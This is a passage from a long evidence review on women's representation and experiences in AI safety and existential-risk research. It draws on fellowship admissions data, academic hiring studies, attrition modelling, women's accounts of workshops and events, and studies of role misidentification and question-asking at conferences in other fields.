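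More governance places probably wouldn't produce equal numbers, though, since men were also a clear majority of Rethink Priorities' governance team. The imbalance may also partly shape people's interests. Ceci and Williams mention an experiment in which female students were more willing to work in a computer science laboratory with nature posters than in one with *Star Wars* posters. On an application form, a woman who chooses governance because the interpretability researchers she has met were all men will look the same as one who simply prefers governance.

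### Recruitment through male networks

Personal contacts are clearly associated with success at MATS. In cohort 10.0, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Only 250 applicants had such a referee, and MATS did not report how many of them were women.

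Even a large difference in contacts would have a modest effect at this stage. If women were half as likely as men to have such a referee, and the referee were the only reason applicants who had one did better, mentors would rank about 8.0% of women and 8.8% of men. That gap is probably an overestimate, and it is still too small to detect in MATS's figures.

Contacts may matter more outside formal admissions, such as when a researcher tells a friend about a programme whose applications close in two weeks, or a team of five hires someone it already knows. Research on other sciences suggests that such contacts tend to be between people of the same gender. *Researchers collaborate with same-gendered colleagues more often than expected* (Holman and Morandin, 2019) found this pattern in co-authorship across the life sciences, where it was slightly stronger than ten years earlier. It found no evidence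 that the pattern was stronger in fields where women are a minority.

An ordinary degree of this tendency is enough to put women at a disadvantage in a field where most of the people hiring are men. Nobody has measured it in AI safety. Adding gender to Roytburg and Miller's data on co-authors would be a start.

### Biased judgement in universities

Most of the evidence on biased judgement comes from universities. Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023), in *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, reviewed studies of tenure-track careers from 2000 to 2020. The three had disagreed in print about how much bias there was, and they worked together for almost five years to settle it. They found that women did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and letters of recommendation, better in hiring, and worse in salaries and in students' ratings of their teaching.

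The evidence for these findings varies in strength. The result on grants comes from 39 studies with more than two million applications, and the result on letters from nine studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary *Has Academia Become More Gender-Fair for Women?*. The pay gap between male and female academics with similar fields and experience was about 3.6%.

In some hiring experiments, academics rate identical CVs under a man's or a woman's name. Ceci and Williams count seven such published experiments, including one of their own. Six found a preference for the woman, and the exception, from 1999, was the oldest and smallest. A closer parallel to choosing fellows is a well-known 2012 experiment in which scientists preferred a man for a post as laboratory manager. The blog post *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring* reports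 that Honeycutt and colleagues repeated it in three new experiments with over 1,100 academics, who preferred the woman.

Records of real hiring show a similar pattern. Women made up 26% of the applicants for the biology posts mentioned above but received 34% of the offers. In a study of computer science hiring published in 2003, women received 0.55 offers per application and men 0.19. That comparison exaggerates any preference for women, because women applied to about six posts each and men to 25, and selective applicants tend to choose posts that suit them. These figures imply that men received more offers per person, about 4.8 compared with 3.3 for women.

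The Association for Women in Science (AWIS, 2023) objected that equal outcomes do not prove equal treatment, since two cars can arrive at the same time even if one had a flat tyre and the other stopped to visit a friend. This objection is somewhat persuasive for grants and journals, because the women who get far enough to compete may have had more to overcome. It is weaker for the CV experiments, which give both applicants the same record, although they do not test whether a woman would have found that record harder to build. AWIS also argues that measures such as double-blind review produced the parity, so abandoning them could undo it.

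Two commentaries published with the review, which APS summarises, consider causes other than individual judgements. Anne Preston argues that the structure of academic careers still drives women away, because competing for tenure is hard to combine with a family. Garr-Schultz and colleagues point to norms that reward independence, competitiveness and self-promotion. A selector can apply such norms identically to everyone and still favour men. This seems relevant to AI safety, where newcomers often have to approach strangers and publicise their own work to get noticed.

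Effective altruists have argued over the review. In 2023, one commenter on the announcement of Athena, a mentorship programme for women in technical AI safety, cited the review to argue that hiring in technical disciplines favours women. Another accused the commenter of cherry-picking, because the review also found disadvantages for women, and noted that it does not cover sexual harassment. The first commenter was right about hiring for university posts, but conceded that they had seen nothing on hiring by companies.

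### Hiring outside universities

Most AI safety researchers do not work in tenure-track posts, so the university evidence applies to them only loosely. Universities have formal hiring procedures, and many have spent years trying to recruit women. A non-profit with five staff may have no formal procedures and may not have made a similar effort to recruit women.

The best evidence on employers in general comes from audit studies, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 such studies from the United States, with 243,202 applications, and found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall. However, women did relatively better in jobs where more of the workers were women. In mostly female jobs, white women had an advantage over white men, while Black women had no such advantage.

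This is the opposite of the pattern Ceci and Williams describe in universities, where women have an advantage even in the most male-dominated disciplines. AI safety is mostly male, so the two bodies of evidence lead to different predictions about it. Neither applies well to the field's employers, because audit studies test how employers respond to applications from strangers, whereas many AI safety employers rely on references, trial projects and people they have already met. MATS's pass rates are more relevant, and they show no large bias. Nobody has published similar figures for jobs at AI safety organisations.

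### Staying and rising

No published data show whether women leave AI safety or existential-risk research sooner than men. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but does not break that figure down by gender. AE Studio found no major difference in the gender ratio between more and less experienced alignment researchers, but its survey included too few women to detect anything but a very large difference.

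In the discussion about Athena, a woman who had worked full-time in AI safety for five years wrote that she had experienced unintentional but systematic behaviour that made it hard for women to stay and advance. She also thought the field was less hostile than neighbouring ones, and had noticed many more women among people who had joined in the previous two years than among those who had joined five or more years earlier. Her account is good evidence that women face such obstacles, but it cannot show how many leave because of them.

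Ceci and Williams report that women are more likely than men to leave university jobs at every rank, including full professor. Children seem to be a major reason. Ceci and Williams cite a survey of postdoctoral researchers at the University of California in which 41% of women who had a child during the post had given up the goal of a research professorship, compared with 20% of men who did. Among those who neither had nor wanted children, about a fifth of both women and men had given it up.

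This may not yet have had its full effect on AI safety, because most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were under 30. The usual route of short fellowships and temporary grants, often in another city, seems at least as hard to combine with caring for a small child as a postdoc is.

A simple model shows how much departures could matter. Let *w* be women's share of newcomers, *g* the field's yearly growth rate, and *a* and *b* the proportions of women and men who leave each year. If these stay constant, women's share of the field settles at

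[*w*/(*g* + *a*)] ÷ [*w*/(*g* + *a*) + (1 − *w*)/(*g* + *b*)].

If women were 28% of newcomers, and 15% of women and 10% of men left each year, women's share of a field that was not growing would settle at 21%. McAleese's headcounts imply growth of about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate the share would settle at 26%. Women's higher departure rate would therefore have little effect on their share while the field grew that fast, but a much larger effect if growth slowed.

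Leaving rates already matter more for senior posts, because those go to people who have stayed. With the same leaving rates, a cohort that began with 28% women would have 23% after five years and 18% after ten. Both figures are well above the 8% of women among MATS's mentors in 2023–24. Unless women leave far faster than this, the low share among mentors must be mostly because few women entered the field in its early years or because few of those who stayed became mentors. If the small early intake is the main reason, the share of women among mentors should rise as recent fellows gain experience. MATS could test this by publishing the gender breakdown of its mentors for each cohort.

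## What do women report from workshops, symposia and other events?

Women who have written about events in these fields mostly say that the rooms were full of men and that people doubted their ability, though some found a friendly community that took them seriously. Few published accounts describe role misidentification, in which a professional is mistaken for someone in another role, such as a partner, an assistant or a student. The clearest account comes from readers of the web forum LessWrong, a neighbouring community, and is more than ten years old.

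### Often the only woman there

A woman who had been a full-time AI safety researcher for five years commented on the 2023 announcement of Athena that she was often the only woman at lab meetings, research workshops and other gatherings. When other women were there, she wrote, they were very often married to men who were also attending.

The low share of women in the field would by itself produce some of this. If women are 10% of the field, as in AE Studio's survey, and the other nine people at a ten-person lab meeting are a random draw from it, a woman will be the only one about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). At a 30-person workshop, the figure is about 5% (0.9²⁹), and even if women were only 5% of the field, it would be under 25%. She did not say how large the workshops she had in mind were, but if they were that large, women must have been even scarcer at them than in the field as a whole, perhaps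 because invitations went out through mostly male networks.

The marriages could lead regular attendees to expect that a woman has come with someone. A man who has met four women at recent workshops, each with a husband in the room, may think it natural to ask a fifth whose wife she is. His experience supports the guess that she has a partner there, but not that the partner is the reason she came. A woman whose husband is at a workshop may well be there for her own work, and many of the wives the researcher met were probably colleagues, since lab meetings seldom admit guests.

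This is an inference from her comment, which did not say that anyone had mistaken her for a partner. She wrote that standing out did not bother her, which she attributed to a quirk of her personality, but she was concerned about other women. She thought it reasonable to hesitate before joining a group in which you are so visibly different, and suspected that the field was losing some women this way.

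*Bridging EA's Gender Gap*, by Bakker and Bos, describes a session at EAGxRotterdam, an effective altruism conference in November 2022, where about 60 people, about 40 of them women, discussed in groups of five why the movement has relatively few women. Some said that joining a group of men can be intimidating, and that this may keep women out of the conversation. At events where people find collaborators through informal conversations, women who stay out of them miss much of the benefit of attending.

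One reader of the Rotterdam post had looked into attendance at effective altruism events in London from 2016 to 2018. As many women as men came for the first time, but the women were much less likely to keep coming after their first, second or third event. This evidence is useful because it is based on what people did, whereas the Rotterdam participants were guessing at causes, but it does not show why the women stopped. Another reader suggested that the women and men might have come from different academic fields, and that people from some fields might be more likely to return, whatever their gender. The London events were also for effective altruists in general, so the women may have lost interest in the subject without having any complaint about the other attendees.

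### Taken for a guest

In *LW Women Entries*, Daenerys published anonymous contributions from women who read LessWrong, when roughly 90% of the forum's users were men. Seven women sent in about 18 pages in total, and one described a meetup that probably took place in 2012.

One of the men there asked a young woman beside him, "So, do you actually read Less Wrong, or did someone drag you here?" The contributor overheard and asked whether he had said this because the woman was wearing heels and lipstick. Flustered, he said that it had nothing to do with her clothes and that most women came to meetups because someone else had dragged them along. The contributor asked whether any woman would feel welcome after such a question, and he began to apologise. The young woman, who turned out to be an avid reader of the site, assured him that she wasn't offended.

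The story is unusually informative because the man explained his reasoning. A woman who is asked a question like this normally has to work out whether her gender prompted it. Here the man said that it had, and that he was relying on his beliefs about women at meetups in general. The contributor thought his belief was wrong, but she objected mainly to how he tested it, because by asking the question he showed a regular reader that he assumed she was an outsider. He could have asked how long she had been reading the site, or which posts she liked best.

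Readers argued at length about what he had meant. One took the question as a joke at the group's own expense, since it implied that people would have to be dragged to such a meeting. This reader thought the contributor had made matters worse by starting an argument about a newcomer in front of her. Others focused on the word "actually", and one asked readers to imagine the same question at a chess club. A man wrote that he would find such a greeting slightly offensive, but that people rarely say such things to men, while a woman may hear them day after day. One reader, who was already unlikely to visit a meetup, said the story made it even less likely.

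After discussing the incident further, the contributor came to believe that the man had made a genuine mistake and had not meant to alienate anyone, and that a more charitable response from her would have gone better. He had still taken a keen reader for a guest because she was a woman. The story is imperfect evidence because it comes from a bystander who was annoyed at the time and may have the wording slightly wrong. The contributor also did not know how the young woman felt about the episode afterwards.

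A reader also pointed out that asking for someone's favourite posts embarrasses a visitor who has never read any. A better question that came out of the discussion was "How did you hear about the group?", which works without having to guess whether the woman being asked is a regular reader or a visitor.

Comparable accounts of women being mistaken for wives, assistants, organisers or students are hard to find from AI safety workshops or existential-risk conferences. Such mistakes may be uncommon there. They may also seem too minor to write about because a woman can correct each one within a minute, even if she has to do so at every conference. Some of the people with the most to tell have also chosen to say little, including the Athena commenter, who did not want to discuss her experiences in depth on a public forum. In a field this small, describing the workshop and the remark could be enough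 to identify everyone involved.

### Doubts about ability

More women report being underestimated, but they seldom describe particular incidents. The strongest charge appears in a forum post from about 2017, *Why & How to Make Progress on Diversity & Inclusion in EA*, whose author had observed and discussed the problem for more than three years. According to the post, sexism in effective altruism is pervasive and includes holding women to higher standards of competence and consistently underestimating their trustworthiness. The author had experienced or seen some of it and heard first-hand accounts of more, but most of the details were confidential.

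Readers therefore cannot check the claim or judge how serious the incidents were. The post cites a book on gender bias to support the general pattern, but evidence about society at large cannot show that effective altruists behave the same way. The author adds that some of the people responsible had acknowledged what they did and credibly promised to improve. If so, at least those incidents were more than one side's interpretation.

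The post also describes a panel at EAGxBerlin, another of the movement's conferences, where someone said the community was merit-based and, as the author understood it, nobody objected. This worried the author, who cited an experiment in which managers discriminated more against women when their organisation described itself as a meritocracy. The Athena commenter, by contrast, credited the AI safety community with trying hard to be meritocratic, despite the obstacles she had met there.

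The author suggests that readers revise their estimates of men's ability downwards and of women's upwards, particularly on first meeting, but concedes that this would penalise men who describe themselves accurately. It could also leave women wondering whether a compliment reflected their work. The author also suggests using trial projects when hiring, which avoids both problems because the employer can look at the work. However, people at a conference have to decide whom to talk to without a trial project.

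At the Rotterdam session, participants felt that people sometimes do not take women seriously enough. They also thought that men dominated discussions, perhaps because men need less encouragement to speak. One person was put off by a sense of competition over who had the best "epistemics", meaning the most careful way of forming beliefs. Bakker and Bos acknowledge that these remarks are weak evidence, because each group spent 15 minutes on causes, some participants had known of effective altruism for only a few weeks, and the organisers' prompts probably influenced the answers. Bakker and Bos do not say how many people held each view. People who chose a session on attracting more women were presumably also more likely than other attendees to think that something was wrong.

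Quadratic Reciprocity, a pseudonymous writer who spent time among AI safety researchers in Berkeley, sometimes felt under constant evaluation, especially for intelligence, even at events meant to be fun. People made important decisions over lunch or at parties, and several said they went to parties mainly for professional reasons. Nothing in this account of the visit concerns gender, and a male newcomer might have felt the same. But being underestimated at a party does more harm when conversations there can affect someone's career.

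The same writer does mention gender in a separate note on what makes arguments unpleasant. In a few conversations, men who were getting angry kept telling the writer, who was fairly calm, that the writer was the emotional one. This stung particularly because of gender stereotypes. The writer does not say where the conversations happened, so they may have had nothing to do with Berkeley or AI safety. They do show how a man can dismiss a woman's argument as emotional instead of answering it, without ever questioning her competence.

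Athena's founder also interviewed women in alignment research and effective altruism before starting the programme, and reported finding specific patterns. The programme's announcement lists bias, family obligations, isolation, a lack of other women and unwanted romantic approaches among the hurdles women may face. It does not give the number of interviews or link any hurdle to a particular woman's account.

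### Exclusion in existential-risk research

The most systematic inquiry into these experiences comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where the researcher SJ Beard worked with Suzy Levy, an outside consultant on diversity and inclusion. CSER's *New Survey into Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies* (2022) asked five short, optional questions. It was also open to people who knew something about the field but did not consider themselves part of it, including anyone who felt that it had excluded them.

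That choice can include people who had already left or never got in, whom a staff survey would miss. But it also attracts people with a grievance, so even if most respondents had reported exclusion, that would not have shown that most people in the field experience it.

Beard and Levy's *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies* combined the survey with in-depth interviews. CSER says a dozen interviews were held, some with its own people. The participants included researchers and operational staff from several existential-risk organisations, and people from advocacy groups and funders. Beard and Levy found many different experiences of marginalisation and exclusion, which could affect the field in subtle and complex ways. They also found that few researchers felt confident dealing with questions of diversity and inclusion. This may help explain why people do not always step in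 when a colleague makes an awkward remark at a workshop, although the published findings don't discuss that situation.

The most concrete finding is that some interviewees struggled to get funding and some were becoming unwilling to ask certain bodies for support, according to a summary of the research, Beard and Levy's *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*. They might then lose contacts as well as money, or have to limit the scope of their work. Interviewees saw a risk that this was holding back the field's growth and creativity. The risk seems real because the field has few large funders, so a researcher who won't approach one may not have many others to try.

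The study recommends changes in representation, funding, leadership, research culture, how researchers construct their research, and how people disagree. CSER's director responded that the project showed "we have work to do", and CSER made a more inclusive community a key goal of its 2024 conference.

The study covers marginalisation of every kind, and its published summaries do not separate women's experiences from those of other groups or say how many people answered the survey. It is therefore good evidence that people in existential-risk research have felt excluded, but weak evidence about how much of this has to do with gender or with events. Beard was also interviewing colleagues, who might have been more candid because they knew the interviewer, or more guarded because they would see the interviewer again at work. The opinions are Beard and Levy's own and not necessarily the centre's.

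### Responses to women who speak up

The way a community responds to complaints affects how many people make them. In *On sexism in the effective altruism community*, a woman who joined the movement in 2019 and has given opening remarks at its main conferences argues that a handful of people cause most of the harm, but she found the reactions of many others exhausting. When she described behavior she wanted a man to stop, people suggested that he might be autistic or might have thought the two of them were closer than they were, though she had said nothing about his intentions.

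In the LessWrong discussion, too, the contributor complained about how the question would make a woman feel, and many of the replies were about whether the man had meant well. Intentions matter when a community is deciding whether to punish someone, but much less when a woman only wants people to stop asking her a particular question.

For years, the woman who wrote the essay blamed herself for not being assertive enough. When she became more direct, she expected the few men she had strained relationships with to be relieved that they no longer had to guess what she wanted, but they hated it. This is only one woman's experience, and those relationships were already bad, so a stranger at a conference might take a correction well. Still, her experience is a reason to doubt that women could solve the problem just by speaking more plainly.

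The discussion of Athena is another example. Several readers criticised the studies in the announcement, and one replied at length about university hiring. A woman then commented that she could see why women might feel excluded, and that such replies would discourage her from starting a project in AI safety or effective altruism. Her comment's score was −10 when another reader began writing a defence of her, and −3 when that reader posted it. She later deactivated her account without giving a reason. Her defender took this as a sign that the field needed programmes like Athena.

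A reader who downvoted the comment said the commenter was objecting to good arguments and evidence out of dislike for the "vibe". One of the critics added that questioning such programmes is also socially risky, and that only two to four people on the forum were willing to do it publicly. The critics' objections to the studies were reasonable, and even the five-year researcher agreed that the studies were poor. But a woman thinking of sharing a story about a workshop could reasonably have concluded from the thread that strangers would dissect it. The shortage of published accounts is therefore weak evidence that little happens at these events.

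### Favourable accounts

Other women are enthusiastic about these fields. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has published an undated page of short quotations from women in AI, existential risk, climate science and arms control. Liv Boeree, co-founder of the charity Raising for Effective Giving, says there that she has found the existential-risk community "extremely welcoming and respectful" and would highly recommend it to any woman interested in the work.

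Carla Zoe Cremer says that people take her ideas seriously and appreciate her work. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that the field underestimates women, because it concerns how people receive her ideas and not just how polite they are. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, found that nearly every conversation she had in the field gave her a new idea or perspective. Carina Prunkl, a senior researcher, encourages women to write directly to women at the organisations that interest them, and says most are happy to share their experiences.

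The institute chose these quotations, so they were unlikely to include a woman who had left the field in frustration. Some of the people quoted also had an interest in attracting others to the work. But accounts of bad experiences also come from a selected group, and there is no reason to think that Boeree or Cremer was insincere. Both kinds of account could be accurate if most people in the field are respectful and a few are not.

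Several critics also had good things to say. The Athena commenter had found neighbouring communities more overtly hostile. Quadratic Reciprocity found people in Berkeley friendlier and more empathetic in person than their arguments online had suggested, and liked their tolerance of social awkwardness. In *On sexism in the effective altruism community*, a woman writes that she does not think the movement is particularly sexist or particularly free of sexism. She loves her job, and credits a few trusted people and the movement's community health team, which handles complaints, with helping her stay.

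### Differences in place, seniority, age and race

Experiences within AI safety can vary greatly between cities. In 2023, an alignment researcher using the pseudonym Lucretia wrote about sexual abuse in Silicon Valley and described the industry there as a hostile environment where she felt unsafe. She then found a safe and welcoming AI research community in another city, where she considered harassment far less pervasive. An honest account from a woman who has only been to events in one of these places might not match the experience of women in the other.

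Seniority also matters. Quadratic Reciprocity noticed that established researchers in Berkeley underestimated how seriously newcomers took their casual remarks, including remarks about someone's abilities. A senior man who assumes that a woman is a student may soon forget it, while she may wonder for weeks whether she seems out of her depth. The same writer thought that people's standing depended less on expertise than one would expect, and more on how and when they had joined. If that is right, it disadvantages women, who made up a smaller share of the people who joined early.

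The Athena commenter believed that women would find it easier to stay and advance if there were more senior women whom newcomers could approach. For a while, it had seemed to her that every senior researcher she asked to mentor her tried to date her instead.

Young women may find it especially hard to tell who is at fault for a bad encounter. *On sexism in the effective altruism community* is by a woman who joined the community at 19. In her early twenties, she accepted some of the blame for most of the harm she experienced because she thought she had been too friendly or had not made her boundaries clear. She attributes this partly to her upbringing, so other women who join at 19 may react differently.

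There is less testimony about race. Lucretia believes, from cases she knows of, that the women most exposed to abuse in Silicon Valley are young newcomers, immigrants with uncertain visas, women without a strong social network, and members of minorities, often of Indian or other Asian descent. Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral student quoted by the Future of Life Institute, writes that the research community may not yet represent the concerns of women and people of colour. She advises anyone in a minority in the room to overcome their inhibition and speak up, because otherwise a blind spot may persist. None of these women says whether people are quicker to mistake a woman of colour for a guest or staff.

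## What has been measured at conferences and workplaces in other fields?

Women doctors and lawyers are far more likely than their male colleagues to report being mistaken for other staff, and women at academic talks ask roughly half as many questions per head as men. Several studies, some with thousands of people, have found each pattern. The causes are less certain. The studies come from medicine, law, biology, psychology and economics, so their figures may not hold for AI safety or existential-risk research.

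### Doctors and lawyers mistaken for other staff

In *Resident Physician Experiences With and Responses to Biased Patients* (2020), de Bourmont, Burra and colleagues asked residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) at three American academic medical centres how patients had treated them over the past year. Of the 331 residents, 232 replied, a good response for this kind of survey. All 115 women who answered said a patient had assumed at least once that they weren't doctors. The published totals imply that about a third of the men had the same experience.

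For *Association of Perceived Role Misidentification With Use of Role Identity Badges*, Foote, Jain and colleagues (2022) asked 161 residents at two Boston hospitals how often people got their role wrong. Of the women, 79% said this happened at least once a week, compared with 24% of the men. De Bourmont and colleagues found a much lower weekly rate. Only 38 of their residents reported weekly mistakes, so even if all 38 were women, they would be a third of the women in the study.

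The Boston residents seem to have counted mistakes by colleagues as well as by patients. Nearly half of them were in surgical specialties, where doctors wear the same scrubs as other staff. Only 39% of the eligible residents completed both rounds of the survey, and those most annoyed by the problem may have been the most willing to take part. This makes it hard to say how often the mistake happens, but the gap between women and men is large in both surveys.

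Law is in one way a better comparison, because lawyers spend much of their working day with other professionals. *You Can’t Change What You Can’t See* (Williams, Multhaup and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey answered by 2,827 American lawyers. About half of the white women, and a larger share of the women of colour, agreed that people had mistaken them for administrative staff, court personnel or cleaners in the past five years. Few white men agreed. One woman wrote that people in her own firm had asked whether she was an administrative assistant, even after she became a partner. *‘Never the Attorney’* (2025), a study of women lawyers, cites a separate survey of about 1,300 lawyers with at least 15 years' experience, in which no man reported such a mistake.

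| Who answered | What they reported | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents at three US medical centres (de Bourmont and colleagues) | A patient assumed they weren't a doctor, at least once in a year | 100% | About 33% |
| Residents at two Boston hospitals (Foote and colleagues) | People got their role wrong at least once a week | 79% | 24% |
| White US lawyers (Williams and colleagues) | People took them for other staff in the past five years | 51% | 7% |
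| US lawyers of colour (Williams and colleagues) | People took them for other staff in the past five years | 58% | 30% |
| Lawyers with 15 or more years' experience (survey cited in *‘Never the Attorney’*) | People took them for non-lawyer employees | 82% | 0% |

Williams and colleagues sent their questionnaire through the mailing lists of bar associations, so the response rate is unknown. Women were 63% of the respondents but 36% of the profession. Lawyers who had experienced bias were probably more likely to respond, which would raise all the figures. This would explain the gap between women and men only if the effect was much stronger among women.

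Ethnicity made less difference among women than among men. Men of colour were 23 percentage points more likely than white men to report the mistake, while women of colour were only 7 points more likely than white women to report it. The wording may hide part of the difference, because respondents rated their agreement with a statement rather than reporting how often the mistake had happened. A woman who had corrected two people in five years could give the same answer as one who corrected someone every week.

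There is less evidence from medicine on this point. In Boston, 12 of the 20 residents from under-represented ethnic groups (60%) reported weekly mistakes about their role, compared with 52% of the others, but 20 people are too few to support a conclusion. *Gender and Racial Discrimination During Residency Training* (John, Dennett and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 papers about residents. In one of them, a survey of 176 American residents, most of the women and most of the Black residents said that people had mistaken their role. John and colleagues did not grade the papers' quality.

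A woman's ethnicity also seems to affect whom people mistake her for. *'Never the Attorney'* draws on online discussions with 13 women lawyers in three groups. White women said clients and colleagues had taken them for secretaries or social workers. Black women told similar stories, but one, who was working for a federal judge, also remembered a lawyer asking whether she was related to the Black defendant he was representing. Another Black woman was in a suit, discussing a case with the opposing lawyer, when a bailiff told her she couldn't sit in the jury box because that was where the attorneys sat.

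The woman who worked for the judge described the situation closest to a conference. At a dinner, another judge's law clerk asked her, "Are you an administrative assistant?" The two had the same job, so ignorance of how courts work can't explain the mistake.

A name badge may help a little. Foote and colleagues gave medical residents badges that read "Doctor", and the share reporting weekly mistakes about their role fell from 50% to 35%. It fell from 58% to 40% among residents who received and wore a badge during the study, but it also fell from 40% to 29% among those who didn't wear one. The two drops differ by about 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of 55 and 85 people. Residents also chose whether to wear the badge. Printing "researcher" or "speaker" on workshop badges would cost almost nothing, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

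The rates would probably be lower at an AI safety workshop. A resident meets many patients and relatives in a week, most of them strangers and some of them frightened or confused. A workshop has fewer strangers, and at some workshops attendees can look each other up in an app beforehand. Hospitals and courts also employ many women in supporting jobs, while at a workshop a woman would most likely be mistaken for an organiser, a student or someone's partner. The direction of the gap seems more likely to hold, since women reported being mistaken for someone in another role much more often than men did in every one of these surveys. That makes the few accounts from events in and around AI safety easier to believe, but it doesn't show how many more there are.

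### Who asks questions after talks

Asking a question after a talk is one of the few chances a newcomer has to be noticed by a whole room. Carter, Croft and colleagues (2018), in *Women's visibility in academic seminars*, recruited colleagues in ten countries to count the questions at 247 departmental seminars, mainly in biology and psychology. Women made up half of the average audience, but their share of the questions was 19 percentage points lower. A man was about two and a half times as likely as a woman to ask a question. The observers knew the study's purpose, but counting questions leaves little room for bias.

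The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Professional Backlash May Keep Women from Speaking Up* describes two studies that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022. In the first, they watched recordings of 193 question-and-answer exchanges after 32 talks at an interdisciplinary conference, where 63% of the 375 attendees were men and 35% were women. Men started 78% of the exchanges, about twice as many per person as women, and were more likely to be among the first four people at the microphone.

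Women have asked fewer questions than men even at an event where they were the majority. Chen, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can We Make Scientific Events More Inclusive?*, studied a congress on animal behaviour that they hosted in Germany in 2023. It had 855 attendees, and 65% of those who gave their pronouns used "she". Women asked 48% of the questions after 134 ordinary talks, which means men asked about twice as many per head. At the plenary talks, which nearly everyone attended, women asked 17 of the 60 questions. Men asked about five times as many per head there, although Chen and colleagues had to estimate the make-up of the audience from registrations.

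Some of the gap may come from a few men who ask many questions. In a survey after the congress, women's odds of having asked at least one question were about 40% lower than men's, a smaller gap than in the questions counted at the talks. The survey is weaker evidence than the counts, because people who enjoyed speaking up may have been more willing to fill it in.

Nobody appears to have counted how many questions men and women ask at AI safety events. If men there also ask twice as many per person, women in an audience of 20 women and 80 men would ask about 11% of the questions. A newcomer judging by the questions would think the field even more male than it is.

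### Why women ask fewer questions

There is only weak evidence that session chairs overlook women. Chen and colleagues also recorded who raised a hand at the German congress. Women did so much less often than men, and when both women and men had a hand up, hosts chose women about as often as one would expect. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate preference for men. In the survey by Carter and colleagues, 11 women and one man wrote, unprompted, that a moderator had failed to pick them. Those women may have been right about their own seminars even if hosts at the congress were fair.

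Seniority explains part of the gap, because senior researchers ask questions more readily and in most fields more of them are men. In Chen and colleagues' survey, comfort with asking questions differed about twice as much between late-career and early-career researchers as between men and women, but women were still less comfortable than men at the same career stage. Carter and colleagues found that women asked a somewhat larger share of the questions in departments with more women on the permanent staff. Seniority may matter more in AI safety, where women seem to be especially scarce in senior posts.

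Women also report more caution about asking questions. Over 90% of both women and men told Carter and colleagues that they sometimes had a question but didn't ask it. Women gave more weight than men did to three reasons for not asking: they couldn't work up the nerve, they worried that they had misunderstood the talk, and they didn't feel clever enough. Men were twice as likely as women to say they asked questions because they thought they had spotted a mistake (33% compared with 16%).

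In the second study by Jarvis and colleagues, 234 people answered a survey six months after a psychology conference. Women were less comfortable than men taking part in question sessions and more afraid that doing so would harm them professionally. Women and men were equally likely to hold questions back, but women did so more out of anxiety and men more to leave time for others.

These answers show that women fear a backlash, but not whether one happens. Raters who didn't know the study's purpose found that women and men in the recordings were equally likely to challenge a speaker and equally likely to be polite. So women who go to the microphone don't seem more timid than men. But women who expected a backlash may have stayed in their seats, so the experience of those who spoke can't settle whether the fear is justified.

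Lower confidence is a plausible explanation for women asking fewer questions, but it has been hard to confirm. At the German congress, women were clearly more likely than men to worry about phrasing a question badly, but people with that worry were not clearly less likely to ask one. People who lacked confidence or felt intimidated by the audience did ask less. Women reported both feelings more often than men, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

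Women also told Chen and colleagues that they would feel more comfortable if the speaker, the host or more of the audience were women, or if the room were smaller. None of these made a detectable difference to what women did at the congress. Carter and colleagues found that women asked a larger share of the questions when the speaker was a man. Inviting more women to speak probably wouldn't get many more women in the audience to ask questions, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

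Women at the congress were about as likely as men to say they had felt heard in conversations during sessions and social activities, but they said they felt less comfortable being themselves. Most people at the congress were women, so these results can't show how women feel at events where most people are men.

### Changing the order and length of question time

Organisers often hear that they should give the first question to a woman, largely because Carter and colleagues found that women asked about 33% of the later questions when a woman went first and 27% when a man did. But the first question may not have caused the difference. If several women in a room have questions, a woman is more likely to go first, and women are also more likely to ask later ones.

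Chen and colleagues tested the advice in an experiment at 40 sessions, telling hosts to give the first question after a talk either to a woman or to a man. Women raised their hands less often than men whoever went first, and starting with a woman did not increase women's share of the later questions. If anything, women asked slightly fewer of them, possibly because the woman who went first had already asked her question, leaving one fewer woman waiting to speak. The advice now has little support, though the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit in a field with very few women, where hearing one woman speak might be more unusual.

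Carter and colleagues had noticed that women asked a larger share of the questions when more questions were asked, perhaps because men tended to ask first. To test whether longer question time would help, they asked speakers in two departments to talk for 40 minutes instead of about 45, and to leave 20 minutes for questions. Question time didn't get any longer, so the idea is still untested. A chair who stops the talk on schedule could run a better trial.

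### How audiences treat women who present

In economics, audiences interrupt speakers throughout a talk, so researchers can measure how audiences treat them. For *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars*, Dupas, Modestino and colleagues (2021) had volunteers record every exchange at hundreds of talks in 2019, and found that women received about 3.5 more questions than men. A revised version (Dupas and colleagues, 2022) put the difference at 3.8 questions, or 12%, across 460 talks by 113 women and 223 men. The difference fell to 2.4 questions after they accounted for the audience, presenter, topic and volunteer. The volunteers were also more likely to rate questions to women as patronising or hostile.

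Most of the 77 volunteers were women, many had signed up at a conference on diversity, and all of them could see who was presenting, so they might have noticed hostility towards women more readily than hostility towards men. However, volunteers who recorded the same talk largely agreed, and male volunteers found the same gaps as female volunteers.

Simonsohn (2021), in *Madam Speaker*, read the same data differently. The average talk drew about 30 questions, and most of the gender gap arose because men were two to three times as likely as women to get very few questions. He thought the difference was probably good for women, because he would rather give a talk that draws many questions than one that draws almost none. Many of the additional questions were suggestions or requests for clarification. Women received only about one more hostile question per ten talks than men did, and slightly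 fewer critical questions.

One of the economists replied that they took no view on the ideal number of questions. They had found that audiences treated women and men differently, and said they would have written the same paper if women had received fewer questions. That is a fair defence of the finding, but it doesn't show that the extra questions were harmful. Simonsohn was right that the early evidence of hostility was weak.

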